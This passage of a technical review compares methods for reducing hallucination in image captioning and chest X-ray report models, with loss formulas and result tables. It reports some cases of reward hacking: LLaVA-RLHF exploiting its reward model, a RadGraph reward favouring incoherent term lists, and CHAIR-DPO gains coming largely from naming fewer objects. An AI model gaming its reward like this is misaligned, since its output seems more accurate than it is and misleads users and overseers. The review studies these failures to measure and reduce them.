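Compagnoni and colleagues trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs no value network, and the model writes no new answers during training. For a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, the loss is

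$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y_w)}{q_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y_l)}{q_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) and *q*<sub>0</sub> again refers to the original model. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

The number *β* controls how far the model drifts, with lower values allowing more change. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The loss has then fallen to 0.41 with *β* at 0.5, but only to 0.56 with *β* at 0.2, so widening the gap further can reduce the loss more at the lower value.

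DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers. Like self-critical training, it therefore lowers the probability of an entire answer that mentions a handbag that isn't in the image, including the answer's correct words.

The table shows the results. Object HalBench consists of 300 MSCOCO images, and GPT-3.5 finds the objects in the model's descriptions.

| Model | AMBER, invented objects | AMBER, coverage | MSCOCO CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | MSCOCO CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | Object HalBench CHAIR<sub>s</sub> |
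|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.6% | 51.7% | 13.9% | 50.6% | 47.4% |
| with *β* = 0.5 | 3.8% | 48.7% | 5.8% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| with *β* = 0.3 | 3.2% | 47.4% | 4.4% | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| with *β* = 0.2 | 3.0% | 46.6% | 3.6% | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 8.1% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| with *β* = 0.2 | 2.6% | 49.7% | 3.1% | 11.8% | 9.2% |

The AMBER figures are the best evidence, because the other two benchmarks use the same 80 categories as the training pairs. Invented objects fell by more than 60% on AMBER with *β* at 0.2, so the effect extended beyond CHAIR's labels.

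Coverage fell in every version, and for LLaVA-1.5 it fell further with each lower *β*. Some other training methods in the same comparison avoided this. MFPO, for example, lowered LLaVA-1.5's share of invented objects on AMBER to 4.1% and raised coverage to 55.7%. REVERSE reached almost the same share of invented objects, 4.0%, but its coverage was only 26.9%.

An example from Compagnoni and colleagues shows both effects of CHAIR-DPO. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 described a woman painting a wall and invented two other people and a chair. After training, it left out all three and correctly added that the woman was wearing glasses. But it also stopped mentioning a couch, which the researchers had not marked as invented.

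The effect on general ability was mixed. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 34.2% to 35.2% (with *β* at 0.2) on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, but fell from 56.4% to 54.7% on AI2D, which tests understanding of diagrams. LLaVA-MORE fell on both, by 2.6 and 2.8 points. *DA-DPO* (2026) likewise found that preference training reduced hallucination but caused some loss of general ability, and that giving more weight to difficult pairs made this loss smaller on most benchmarks.

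### How much of the gain comes from naming fewer objects

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, independently tested the published CHAIR-DPO version of LLaVA-1.5 on 500 MSCOCO images.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 7B | With CHAIR-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | 14.4% | 3.9% |
| Object recall | 80.5% | 65.1% |
| F1 | 76.9 | 76.5 |
| Different kinds of object per caption | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Words per caption | 90 | 78 |

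Lee confirmed that CHAIR-DPO lowers CHAIR<sub>i</sub> but also found that it lowers recall by 15 points, three times the drop in coverage on AMBER. It did not significantly change F1, the measure that Nguyen and colleagues used as a reward, which counts each kind of object once per caption.

Lee then tested how far the original model could match this by stopping earlier. Lee made the model more likely to finish by adding a constant to the end marker's score at every step, and raised the constant until the model's recall matched that of CHAIR-DPO. The original model's CHAIR<sub>i</sub> was then 6.3%, so stopping early reproduced 77% of the gain without any training. The share was 61% on another 500 images and 64% on AMBER.

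At equal recall, CHAIR-DPO's CHAIR<sub>i</sub> was still 2.4 points lower on the first set of images and 4.6 points lower on the second, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The training therefore made the captions more accurate, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

Comparing captions of equal length would have missed most of this. When Lee matched word count instead of recall, early stopping reproduced only 14% of the gain. CHAIR-DPO's captions are still fairly long but name fewer kinds of object. When Lee made the model write more, it recovered only 9% of the lost recall, and 96% of the added object mentions repeated objects already named.

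Other tests in the study suggest that CHAIR-DPO did little to improve how the model uses the image. The trained model's accuracy on POPE was 0.3 to 0.7 points below the original model's. Lee also took the original model's captions and measured how training had changed the probability of each object word. Words for invented objects had become about 42% less probable, and words for real ones about 3% less. But the gap between the two was the same when Lee swapped the image for an unrelated one. The model seems to have learned which objects are risky to mention after a given text, rather than to check whether they are in the image.

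This last test can detect a stronger link to the image. For RLAIF-V, a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on feedback from another model, most of the gap disappeared when Lee swapped the image.

Restoring the missing objects brought back most of the errors. On the second set of images, Lee took objects that the original model had named with high confidence and added them to the CHAIR-DPO captions. Recall rose from 64.6% to 79.5%, but the share of invented objects, counting each kind once per caption, rose from 7.6% to 25.0%, compared with 26.9% for the original model.

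Lee's study covers one base model and one prompt, and it did not test the model trained with OCS. Loss of coverage explains much of CHAIR-DPO's gain, but it can't explain the OCS model's improvement in the same way, because that model lost only about one point of recall. However, only Nguyen and colleagues have reported the OCS model's recall, and they trained the model on the same kind of score that they used to test it.

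### Beyond the 80 categories

Neither OCS on MSCOCO nor CHAIR-DPO directly penalises invented objects outside the 80 MSCOCO categories. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limit by using two detectors that can search for any object by name. An object counts as real if both detectors find it and as invented if neither does. If they disagree, the method ignores the object.

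Peng and colleagues also made the preference pairs more precise. Both answers in a pair are single sentences that continue the same correct description, and only one contains an invented object. Training therefore has less effect on words unrelated to the error.

Training on 8,600 such pairs cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's responses with an invented object from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 14.6% on AMBER. Scores on four tests of general ability stayed the same or improved, except for a 0.1-point drop on one. The main comparison leaves out AMBER's coverage score. This matters because the preferred sentences all refer to at least one object the description has already mentioned, which could teach the model to repeat itself instead of naming something new.

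These experiments mostly used models from 2023, but *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) reports a result for Qwen2-VL 2B, a small model from 2024. A modified DPO loss, designed to make the model's preference depend more on relevant context, lowered Qwen2-VL's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 36% in relative terms. LLaVA-1.5 had a larger reduction with CHAIR-DPO, but the methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models benefit less.

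Rewards based only on objects also miss wrong attributes, such as a red sofa described as blue. *SC-Captioner* (2025) extends the reward to attributes and relations. The model writes a caption and then corrects it, and a program compares both versions with a reference caption. The reward rises when the correction adds a missing detail or removes a wrong one, and falls when it adds a wrong detail or removes a correct one. Deleting every uncertain detail is therefore a less effective way to raise this reward than to raise 1 − CHAIR<sub>i</sub>. But adding a true detail that is missing from the reference can still lower the reward.

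## Experiments that reward correct statements

Several methods score everything a caption states, not only the objects it names. Their results depend partly on whether the remaining errors are counted by people, by a benchmark with its own scoring method, or by the judge that gave the rewards.

### MOCHa and contradictions with the references

Ben-Kish and colleagues developed MOCHa in 2023 for models that write one-sentence captions. It uses a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *p* is the probability that a caption contradicts the human references, the fidelity reward is *r<sub>f</sub>* = 1 − 2*p*. An adequacy reward *r<sub>a</sub>*, a rescaled BERTScore, encourages captions that say as much as the references do. The third term penalizes drift from the original model:

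$$r=\alpha\,r_f+(1-\alpha)\,r_a-\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(\hat c)}{q_0(\hat c)}$$

Here *ĉ* is the caption, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is again the original model. The first two rewards have equal weight (*α* = 0.5), and PPO trains the model on ten sampled captions per image.

The fidelity reward detects only some invented details. If the reference describes a boy with an umbrella, a caption about a woman with an umbrella contradicts it. But a reference about a woman on the phone doesn't rule out a bench, so adding one to the caption may not lower the reward.

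Ben-Kish and colleagues trained the larger version of BLIP with the full reward, then without each of the first two terms.

| Reward | CIDEr | BERTScore | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 138.4 | 0.679 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Full reward | 139.6 | 0.682 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Without fidelity | 142.3 | 0.691 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| Without adequacy | 132.9 | 0.660 | 1.5% | 2.3% |

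The version without fidelity tests similarity rewards alone, which Nguyen and colleagues never did. Trained with only BERTScore and the drift penalty, the model improved on both similarity scores but also invented more objects. The rise in CHAIR<sub>s</sub> means about 45 more captions with an invented object across 5,000 images, slightly more than chance would readily explain. This agrees with the results for CIDEr, although it comes from one model and one training run.

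Without adequacy, the model invented the fewest objects but became vague. For a photograph of a vintage car in a field, it wrote "Spectators could enjoy the old fashions of the fifties", which doesn't contradict the photograph but describes almost nothing in it.

The full reward's improvement on CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is small enough to be due to chance. Better evidence comes from OpenCHAIR, which the same team built but did not use as a reward. On that metric, the share of invented objects fell by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points for all four models they trained. Neither metric shows whether the captions also mentioned fewer real objects.

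### ClaimDiff-RL

MOCHa's checker never sees the image, and its single probability doesn't identify the wrong statement. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses both problems by comparing long captions one difference at a time:

1. The model in training, called the actor, writes a detailed caption.
2. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the image, this caption and a reference caption that Gemini wrote for the same image.
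3. The judge lists the differences between the captions and checks each one against the image. It may find that either caption is right, or both, or neither.
4. For each difference, it gives each caption's error a type and a severity: 3 for a false statement, 2 for an omitted or incomplete detail, and 1 for a flaw of style.
5. A program converts these errors into a reward.

The default weights for severities 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If *E<sub>A</sub>* is the total weight of the actor's errors, *E<sub>B</sub>* that of the reference's errors and *D* the number of differences, the two versions of the reward are

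$$R_{\text{relative}}=\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{E_A-E_B}{1.6\,D},\qquad R_{\text{actor-only}}=1-\frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}$$

Suppose the captions of the woman on the phone differ in three details.

| Detail | Actor's caption | Reference | Image | Actor's error | Reference's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture | sits on a bench | stands | stands | 1.6 | 0 |
| Handbag | not mentioned | mentioned | present | 1.25 | 0 |
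| Coat | red | brown | red | 0 | 1.6 |

The relative reward is 0.37 and the actor-only reward is 0.41. If the actor had written that she was standing, only two differences would remain, and the rewards would be 0.55 and 0.61. The judge never uses the reference as ground truth, so the correct red coat does not lower the actor's reward. The relative reward also gives the actor credit for the reference's mistake, which encourages the actor to state details that the reference gets wrong or leaves out.

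The severity weights determine how much the model should guess. If the reference gives the correct colour of a coat and the model is unsure of it, the penalty is 1.25 for leaving the colour out and 1.6 for getting it wrong. Ignoring small changes in the number of differences, guessing lowers the expected penalty if the guess has more than a 22% chance of being right. With equal weights, guessing lowers it if the guess has any chance of being right. The researchers trained models with three sets of weights and counted errors per caption on 160 images.

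| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | False statements | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The model could also avoid errors by hedging, for example by calling the coat "red or brown". The judge's instructions count this as an error if the image is clear. A program also reduces the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond one per 90 words. Without that penalty, the model used 1.75 hedges per 100 words instead of 0.89.

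The researchers applied the method to Qwen3-VL 32B. They first fine-tuned it on Gemini's captions of 2 million images, then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images. For comparison, they trained other copies on a single score from 0 to 10, also given by Gemini. Training on the single score quickly reduced false statements, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts, even though the scoring instructions mentioned coverage. Training on the actor-only reward reduced false statements more slowly, without a large rise in omissions.

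Gemini identified and counted the false statements in these comparisons, although people wrote the reference captions for the 160 test images. Gemini had also written the captions for fine-tuning and the references for the reward, and had acted as the judge in training. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and found 87% correct. They checked only errors that Gemini had reported, so the audit doesn't show how many errors Gemini missed.

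Across captions, the number of false statements counted by a second judge, GPT-5.2, correlated only moderately with Gemini's count, at 0.65 for the model before reinforcement learning and about 0.45 for the two trained versions. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to subtler remaining errors. Alternatively, training may have removed the errors Gemini detects and left those it misses, which would also lower the correlation.

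With the relative reward, Gemini still found a false statement in 111 of the 160 captions. It found one in only 77 when it judged the same captions without the human references, so a judge given only the image evidently misses many errors.

Capability, a captioning benchmark by other researchers, provides the independent evidence. It scores objects, colours, counts and other details by F1. The average rose from 69.5 to 71.5 with the relative reward, with the largest gains in spatial relations (57.9 to 64.2) and counts (44.1 to 49.8). It was 69.3 with the actor-only reward and fell to 67.9 or 65.8 with the single mark, depending on whether the judge saw a reference. F1 rewards coverage as well as correctness, and only the relative reward, which encourages the model to say more, raised the average. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that the captions improved, but the claim that they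 contain fewer false statements depends on Gemini.

### VCap

The references for ClaimDiff-RL come from a stronger model than the one being trained. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much weaker references, written by Qwen3-VL 8B before that same model is trained. A separate vision-language model looks for facts in the reference that the new caption omits or contradicts, and counts a problem only if the image confirms it.

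This judge gives marks from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, which form the reward

$$r=0.05\,s_{\text{corr}}+0.04\,s_{\text{comp}}+0.01\,s_{\text{text}}$$

When text quality is equal, a caption that scores 6 for correctness and 9 for completeness earns the same reward as one that scores 10 for correctness and 4 for completeness. The model can therefore offset a four-point loss in correctness with a five-point gain in completeness.

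Lu and colleagues argue that even a weak reference can train a better model. Suppose an image contains *N* facts, the reference mentions *m* of them at random, and the caption gets *e* of the *N* wrong. The probability that none of these errors concerns a fact in the reference is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

With 50 facts and three errors, a reference that mentions 10 of the facts has a 0.50 probability of exposing none of the errors. For a reference that mentions 20, the probability is 0.21. A poor reference exposes fewer errors per caption but still favours captions with fewer errors. Lu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the references affects how fast the model improves but not its final performance.

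The weak point is the assumption that errors are random, since a model probably overlooks and invents similar things each time it describes an image. If both captions mention the same nonexistent bench, comparing them won't expose the error. The judge is also instructed to look for objects that aren't in the image, but that again depends on the judge detecting them unaided.

Lu and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on about 29,000 images. For a second round, they started again from the original model and used references written by the model trained in the first round. They also repeated the first round with parts of the reward removed. The factuality and coverage scores in the table come from the benchmark CapMAS, and the precision and recall scores come from DecapBench.

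| Version | Factuality | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 76.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| First round | 81.5 | 74.0 | 87.8 | 58.8 |
| Second round | 86.4 | 74.2 | 86.4 | 60.9 |
| First round, no correctness mark | 76.0 | 73.3 | 87.0 | 58.6 |
| First round, no completeness mark | 81.0 | 72.9 | 87.9 | 55.3 |
| First round, judge sees no reference | 76.3 | 70.2 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
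| First round, judge sees no image | 81.4 | 73.8 | 86.9 | 56.5 |

Other researchers designed both benchmarks, and neither was used as the training reward, but both rely on automatic judges. The training improved both correctness and coverage, which CHAIR-DPO did not. This is the best evidence in this group that a current model can hallucinate less without saying less overall.

Lu and colleagues write that every metric improved from the first round to the second, but precision fell from 87.8 to 86.4. Without the correctness mark, the gain in factuality on one benchmark disappeared, but most of the gain in precision on the other remained.

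Surprisingly, a judge that saw only the two captions trained the model almost as well as one that also saw the image. The reference, however, was essential. Perhaps a model's invented details vary more between attempts than its correct ones, so a disagreement between two captions is a sign of error. If so, the image contributed much less to these gains than its role in settling disagreements suggests.

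The results on video are worse. The share of VCapsBench questions that the model's descriptions addressed rose from 71.7% to 83.6%, but the inconsistency rate also rose, from 11.8% to 13.7%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the added detail, which creates more chances to be wrong. That doesn't fully account for the rise, because the rate, judging by the published figures, is already a share of the questions addressed. The extra questions may have been harder, but the descriptions did not become more accurate overall.

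Lu and colleagues also had people check the captions that the trained model and four much larger or commercial models wrote for 500 images. A judge model flagged possible errors, a program filtered them, and annotators confirmed or rejected the rest.

| Model | Confirmed false statements | Confirmed omissions | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCap, second round | 494 | 4,137 | 1,511 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 442 | 4,289 | 497 |
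| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 576 | 6,964 | 446 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 593 | 9,749 | 351 |
| GPT-5.4 | 996 | 7,997 | 372 |

About one false statement per caption is impressive for texts of 1,500 words, though few readers would want captions that long. But the human evaluation did not include the original Qwen3-VL 8B, so it doesn't show how much the training reduced the model's errors. It also counts only errors that the judge proposed.

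Only 44% of the false statements the judge proposed passed both the filter and the human check, which suggests that using such a model unsupervised is risky. The VCap reward agreed with people 61% of the time about which of two captions was better. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but they counted ties as agreement, which inflates the 61% figure.

### Rewards for fitting the image

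A reward can also work without reference captions. In *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapt a model separately to each image it describes. The model writes five candidate captions, and CLIP scores how similar each one is to the image. A classifier, trained on captions with errors inserted by a language model, estimates the probability that each caption is free of hallucination. The reward is the sum of the two scores. After five small updates to about 0.004% of its parameters, the model writes its final caption, and the parameters return to their original values.

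They tested the method on AMBER, whose scores are not part of the reward.

| Model | Reward | Invented objects | Captions with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | None | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| | Similarity | 7.3% | 31.6% | 50.1% |
| | Similarity and classifier | 6.7% | 30.8% | 49.9% |
| InstructBLIP | None | 8.8% | 38.2% | 52.2% |
| | Similarity | 7.0% | 33.2% | 54.5% |
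| | Similarity and classifier | 6.5% | 31.6% | 54.1% |

CLIP similarity alone accounted for most of the drop in captions that mention an invented object. Coverage fell by about a point for LLaVA and rose by two for InstructBLIP. CLIP often misses a single wrong detail, but here it only had to rank five captions of the same image.

The gains may be overstated. The scores without a reward are identical to those published with AMBER, so Zhao and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the original models with the same beam search. Beam search reduced hallucination in many of the 2018 captioning models and might explain part of the gains. Their comparison with the decoding method VCD is even less reliable. They report that 80.5% of the objects LLaVA mentioned with VCD were invented, which suggests a faulty set-up. Yu and colleagues found only a moderate increase in hallucination with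 the same method.

*VES-RFT* rewards the model for using the image. According to its supplementary material, the reward is higher if the image makes the model more certain of its answer. A second part of the reward is for correct answers, using the scoring rules of POPE, CHAIR and AMBER. Accuracy on POPE rose from 82.0% to 87.0% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 84.8% to 88.9% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

These gains are on a measure that was rewarded in training, and they concern yes/no answers, not descriptions. The researchers used the same checker in training and testing and present this as a safeguard against reward hacking, but it would hide reward hacking instead. Some of the figures also can't be right. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL an accuracy of 84.8% and an F1 of 70.9% before training, but half of POPE's questions have the answer yes, so that accuracy implies an F1 of at least about 80%.

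### Training on the invented words themselves

All the rewards above apply to a whole caption, including its correct words. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, designed a loss, DPA, that compares only the phrases that are wrong. They start from a correct answer, such as "A young man in a white shirt", and replace details to get "A young woman in a black dress". With *N* replaced phrases, the loss is

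$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{q(\text{correct}_i)}{q(\text{correct}_i)+q(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

where *q* is the probability the model gives to a phrase, given the image and the words before it. If "white shirt" has a probability of 0.3 and "black dress" 0.1, the loss for this pair is 0.29. Lowering "black dress" to 0.05 reduces it to 0.15. The shared words "a young" and "in a" don't enter the formula. A second term in DPA's training penalizes drift from the original model.

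The training set had 21,500 questions and instructions, each with a correct and an altered answer. Many of the substitutes were objects that often appear with the real one, so the training targets the language prior. But the model generates no text during training, so the altered answers may include mistakes it wouldn't make and leave out some that it would.

The table shows scores before and after training. The last column is F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions.

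| Model | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> (%) | AMBER, invented objects (%) | AMBER, coverage (%) | AMBER, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.0 → 41.4 | 7.8 → 6.6 | 51.0 → 53.0 | 74.7 → 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 47.2 → 45.4 | 6.6 → 6.4 | 51.9 → 52.6 | 73.1 → 86.5 |
| VILA-1.5 13B | 33.0 → 30.0 | 9.9 → 9.1 | 63.3 → 63.9 | 82.2 → 87.9 |

Coverage rose slightly in all three models, so they did not improve by naming fewer objects. However, the reductions in invented objects were modest. CHAIR-DPO reduced invented objects much more with LLaVA-1.5 7B, but it also lowered coverage. Sarkar and colleagues also took the 7B model's starting scores from other papers, so small differences in set-up could account for part of the gain.

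The 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 gained 13 points on the yes/no questions, but its descriptions hardly changed. The gain was probably due in part to the training set, which included such questions.

On VQAv2, which tests general ability with questions about images, the 7B model scored 78.5 both before and after training. Two earlier methods that also fine-tuned it to reduce hallucination each lowered that score to 77.6.

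### Learning from human feedback

People can also mark which passages in a description are wrong. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) used such annotations for fine-grained preference training of InstructBLIP, and human evaluators found 41% fewer hallucinations afterwards. Among the methods discussed here, this is the clearest human comparison of a model's hallucinations before and after training. The result covers only one model from 2023, and the 41% figure doesn't show whether the descriptions also lost correct details.

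Reward hacking can still happen when a reward model has to generalize from human feedback. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on people's choices between answers, then used it to train LLaVA-RLHF with reinforcement learning. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, they report that the model being trained exploited weaknesses in this reward. To reduce this, they gave the reward model additional facts about each image, such as human-written captions.

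Results that Sarkar and colleagues compiled on MMHal-Bench suggest that the final version still did not hallucinate less often. In this test, GPT-4 compares answers with human-written ones and grades them from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning raised the average grade from 1.76 to 2.05 for the 7B model and from 2.43 to 2.53 for the 13B model. However, the share of answers with a hallucination also rose, from 67% to 68% for the 7B model and from 55% to 57% for the 13B model.

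## Evidence from medical image reports

Training experiments often use chest X-ray reports to test clinical accuracy, because hospitals already store the scans with a written report. MIMIC-CXR, the largest public collection, contains 377,110 images and about 228,000 reports, all from one hospital in Boston. The reports are also a hard test for any score based on similarity. Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal point out in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* that most of a report describes normal anatomy, and the finding that matters may take up one or two words.

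Suppose the reference report is "The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion." and a model writes "The heart size is normal. There is pleural effusion." Without "no", the model's report falsely describes fluid around the lungs, but it still scores 0.84 on BLEU-2 and 0.95 on ROUGE-L. The correct report "Cardiac size is within normal limits. No effusion." scores only 0.23 and 0.56. In a 100-word report that otherwise matched the reference, the missing "no" would lower BLEU-2 only to 0.98.

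### Measures that compare findings

The simplest clinical measure is label agreement. A program such as CheXpert or CheXbert labels which of 14 categories, such as pneumonia or pleural effusion, are described as present in the generated and reference reports. Researchers then calculate precision, recall and F1 over findings instead of objects, using the reference as ground truth. In the example above, the missing "no" turns a negative label into a positive one, so label agreement detects the error.

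RadGraph F1 is more detailed. It uses another program to extract medical terms from each report, label them (for example, as present or absent) and link related terms, such as "effusion" and its location. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses three versions of the score as a reward. The first matches terms and labels, the second also checks whether a term has any links, and the third checks the type of each link and which term it leads to.

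Dawidowicz and colleagues made small changes to real reports and scored each changed version against its original. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Change | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | CheXbert | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an irrelevant sentence | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Remove the sentence about the disease | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Replace an uninformative word | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
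| Change the location of the disease | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

BLEU-4 penalized the missing diagnosis in the same way as a missing stock phrase. CheXbert detected the missing disease but not the wrong location, because its categories don't distinguish left from right. RadGraph F1 detected both errors, but it can give low scores even when two reports agree that a scan is normal. When Dawidowicz and colleagues compared 207 normal reports with a standard text that also described a normal scan, RadGraph F1 averaged 0.23 and BLEU-4 0.15, while CheXpert's F1 was 0.91.

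Newer measures are designed to imitate radiologists' judgments. RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, label agreement and RadGraph F1 (*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), while GREEN uses a language model to list clinically significant errors and matching findings. In *ReFINE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to write three versions of each of 8,000 real reports, with increasing numbers of errors. They then trained a smaller language model to rank the versions and score six types of error separately, including false findings.

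The table shows how well each measure's ranking of reports agrees with radiologists' error counts. The figures are values of Kendall's tau, which is 0 for an unrelated ranking and 1 for an identical one. ReXVal covers chest X-rays, and RaTE-Eval has single sentences from reports on nine types of scan.

| Measure | ReXVal | RaTE-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.49 | 0.15 |
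| BERTScore | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Label agreement (CheXbert vectors) | 0.49 | – |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| RadCliQ | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| GREEN | 0.64 | – |
| ReFINE | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.35 means that the two rankings put 67% of report pairs in the same order, and 0.75 means 88%. On ReXVal, label agreement and RadGraph F1 are hardly better than ROUGE-L and BERTScore, so clinical measures don't necessarily match radiologists' judgments of report quality more closely. ReFINE leads on RaTE-Eval partly because it was trained on other examples from the same dataset.

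ReXVal also contains no text written by a model. Its 200 "generated" reports are real reports about other patients, which the researchers selected because they resembled the reference on one of four metrics. On 100 model-written reports, ReFINE's tau was only 0.23. Radiologists judged those reports by different criteria, including grammar, so the change in authorship may not explain the whole drop.

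ReFINE's separate score for false findings correlated with the radiologists' counts on ReXVal (tau = 0.68). Such a score would suit tests of whether training reduces false findings, but most training studies report label agreement and RadGraph F1 instead.

### Similarity rewards against clinical rewards

Researchers have used clinical rewards since at least 2019, when Liu, Hsu and colleagues combined CIDEr with agreement on disease labels. Miura and colleagues later rewarded reports for matching the reference's medical terms and for being logically consistent with it. Delbrouck and colleagues introduced a reward based on RadGraph in 2022. These studies used much smaller models than those in use today.

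In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on MIMIC-CXR with the help of a disease classifier, then trained it with a variant of GRPO, using BLEU-4 as the reward. BLEU-4 rose from 0.118 to 0.143, label F1 from 0.474 to 0.506, and RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246.

Clinical rewards gave worse results. Training on label F1 collapsed early because the reward varied too much between reports on the same scan. Training on RadGraph F1 improved that score, but the other scores stayed well below those from the BLEU-4 reward. The RadGraph F1 reward can favour incoherent strings of medical terms, which is a form of reward hacking.

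BLEU probably works better for medical image reports than for photo captions because radiologists use standard phrases, so a report with the right findings tends to use the same words as the reference. Guo and colleagues sampled four reports per scan and checked whether BLEU-4 and label F1 agreed on which were above average. The two metrics agreed 76% of the time before reinforcement learning and 81% afterwards. Part of that rise may come from the four reports becoming more alike, which would produce more ties on both scores.

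Both BLEU-4 and RadGraph F1 influenced this model. At regular intervals, training restarted from the version with the best validation score, which included RadGraph F1. The two kinds of metric do not always improve together. In a version without the penalty for drifting from the original model, BLEU-4 still reached 0.132, but label F1 fell to 0.463, below its value before reinforcement learning.

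In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B with label F1, a clinical measure, as the only reward, with label F1 plus a quarter of BLEU-2, and with label F1 first and BLEU-2 added later. Training on label F1 alone raised label F1 from 0.385 to 0.514 but lowered BLEU-4 from 0.094 to 0.046. Adding BLEU-2 later brought BLEU-4 back to 0.097 and left label F1 at 0.516.

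The results suggest that BLEU-4 can double with almost no change in label agreement. They give weaker support to Lu and colleagues' conclusion that mixing the two rewards from the start forces the model to sacrifice accuracy for style. The version trained that way had a label F1 of 0.510, and a gap of 0.004 to 0.006 between single training runs could easily be chance.

Zhao, Xia and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation*, come closest to a direct comparison. Their system, KERM, is built on LLaVA-1.5 7B and adds medical sentences retrieved for each scan. One of its two rewards is label F1, and the other is a GPT-3.5 score for how similar the generated report is to the reference in meaning and writing style. Using each reward alone gave nearly identical results. Label F1 was 0.317 with the label reward and 0.315 with the similarity reward, and BLEU-4 was 0.106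 and 0.112 respectively. They write that the label reward helped more with wording and the similarity reward more with diagnosis, but their table shows slight differences in the opposite direction.

The loss printed in KERM also has the wrong sign, so minimising it would make high-reward reports less probable. Since the scores improved, the mistake may be only in the paper, as with LLaVA-Chef's weight.

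*SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that similarity rewards can help. The method converts each sentence into a vector and rewards reports whose sentences are close to those of the reference, in any order. Across three small models and two datasets, the average relative gains were 6.8% in BERTScore, 7.8% in RadGraph F1 and 4.5% in CheXbert F1. The reward may still barely penalize a report for dropping a "no". If four of five sentences match the reference perfectly and the fifth has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to its counterpart, the main version of the reward falls only from 1 to 0.99.

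### Whether invented findings became rarer

Lu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues do not count invented findings, and Guo and colleagues illustrate the reduction in hallucinated content with example reports. Precision and recall allow a rough estimate. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, then for every 100 findings in the references, the model reports about

$$100\,R\left(\frac1P-1\right)$$

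findings that the references don't contain. The last column of the table gives this estimate.

| Study | Reward | Precision | Recall | Unsupported findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | None | 0.526 | 0.431 | 39 |
| | BLEU-4 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 34 |
| Lu and colleagues | None | 0.441 | 0.386 | 49 |
| | Label F1 | 0.486 | 0.617 | 65 |
| | Label F1, then BLEU-2 added | 0.493 | 0.614 | 63 |
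| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 similarity | 0.359 | 0.280 | 50 |
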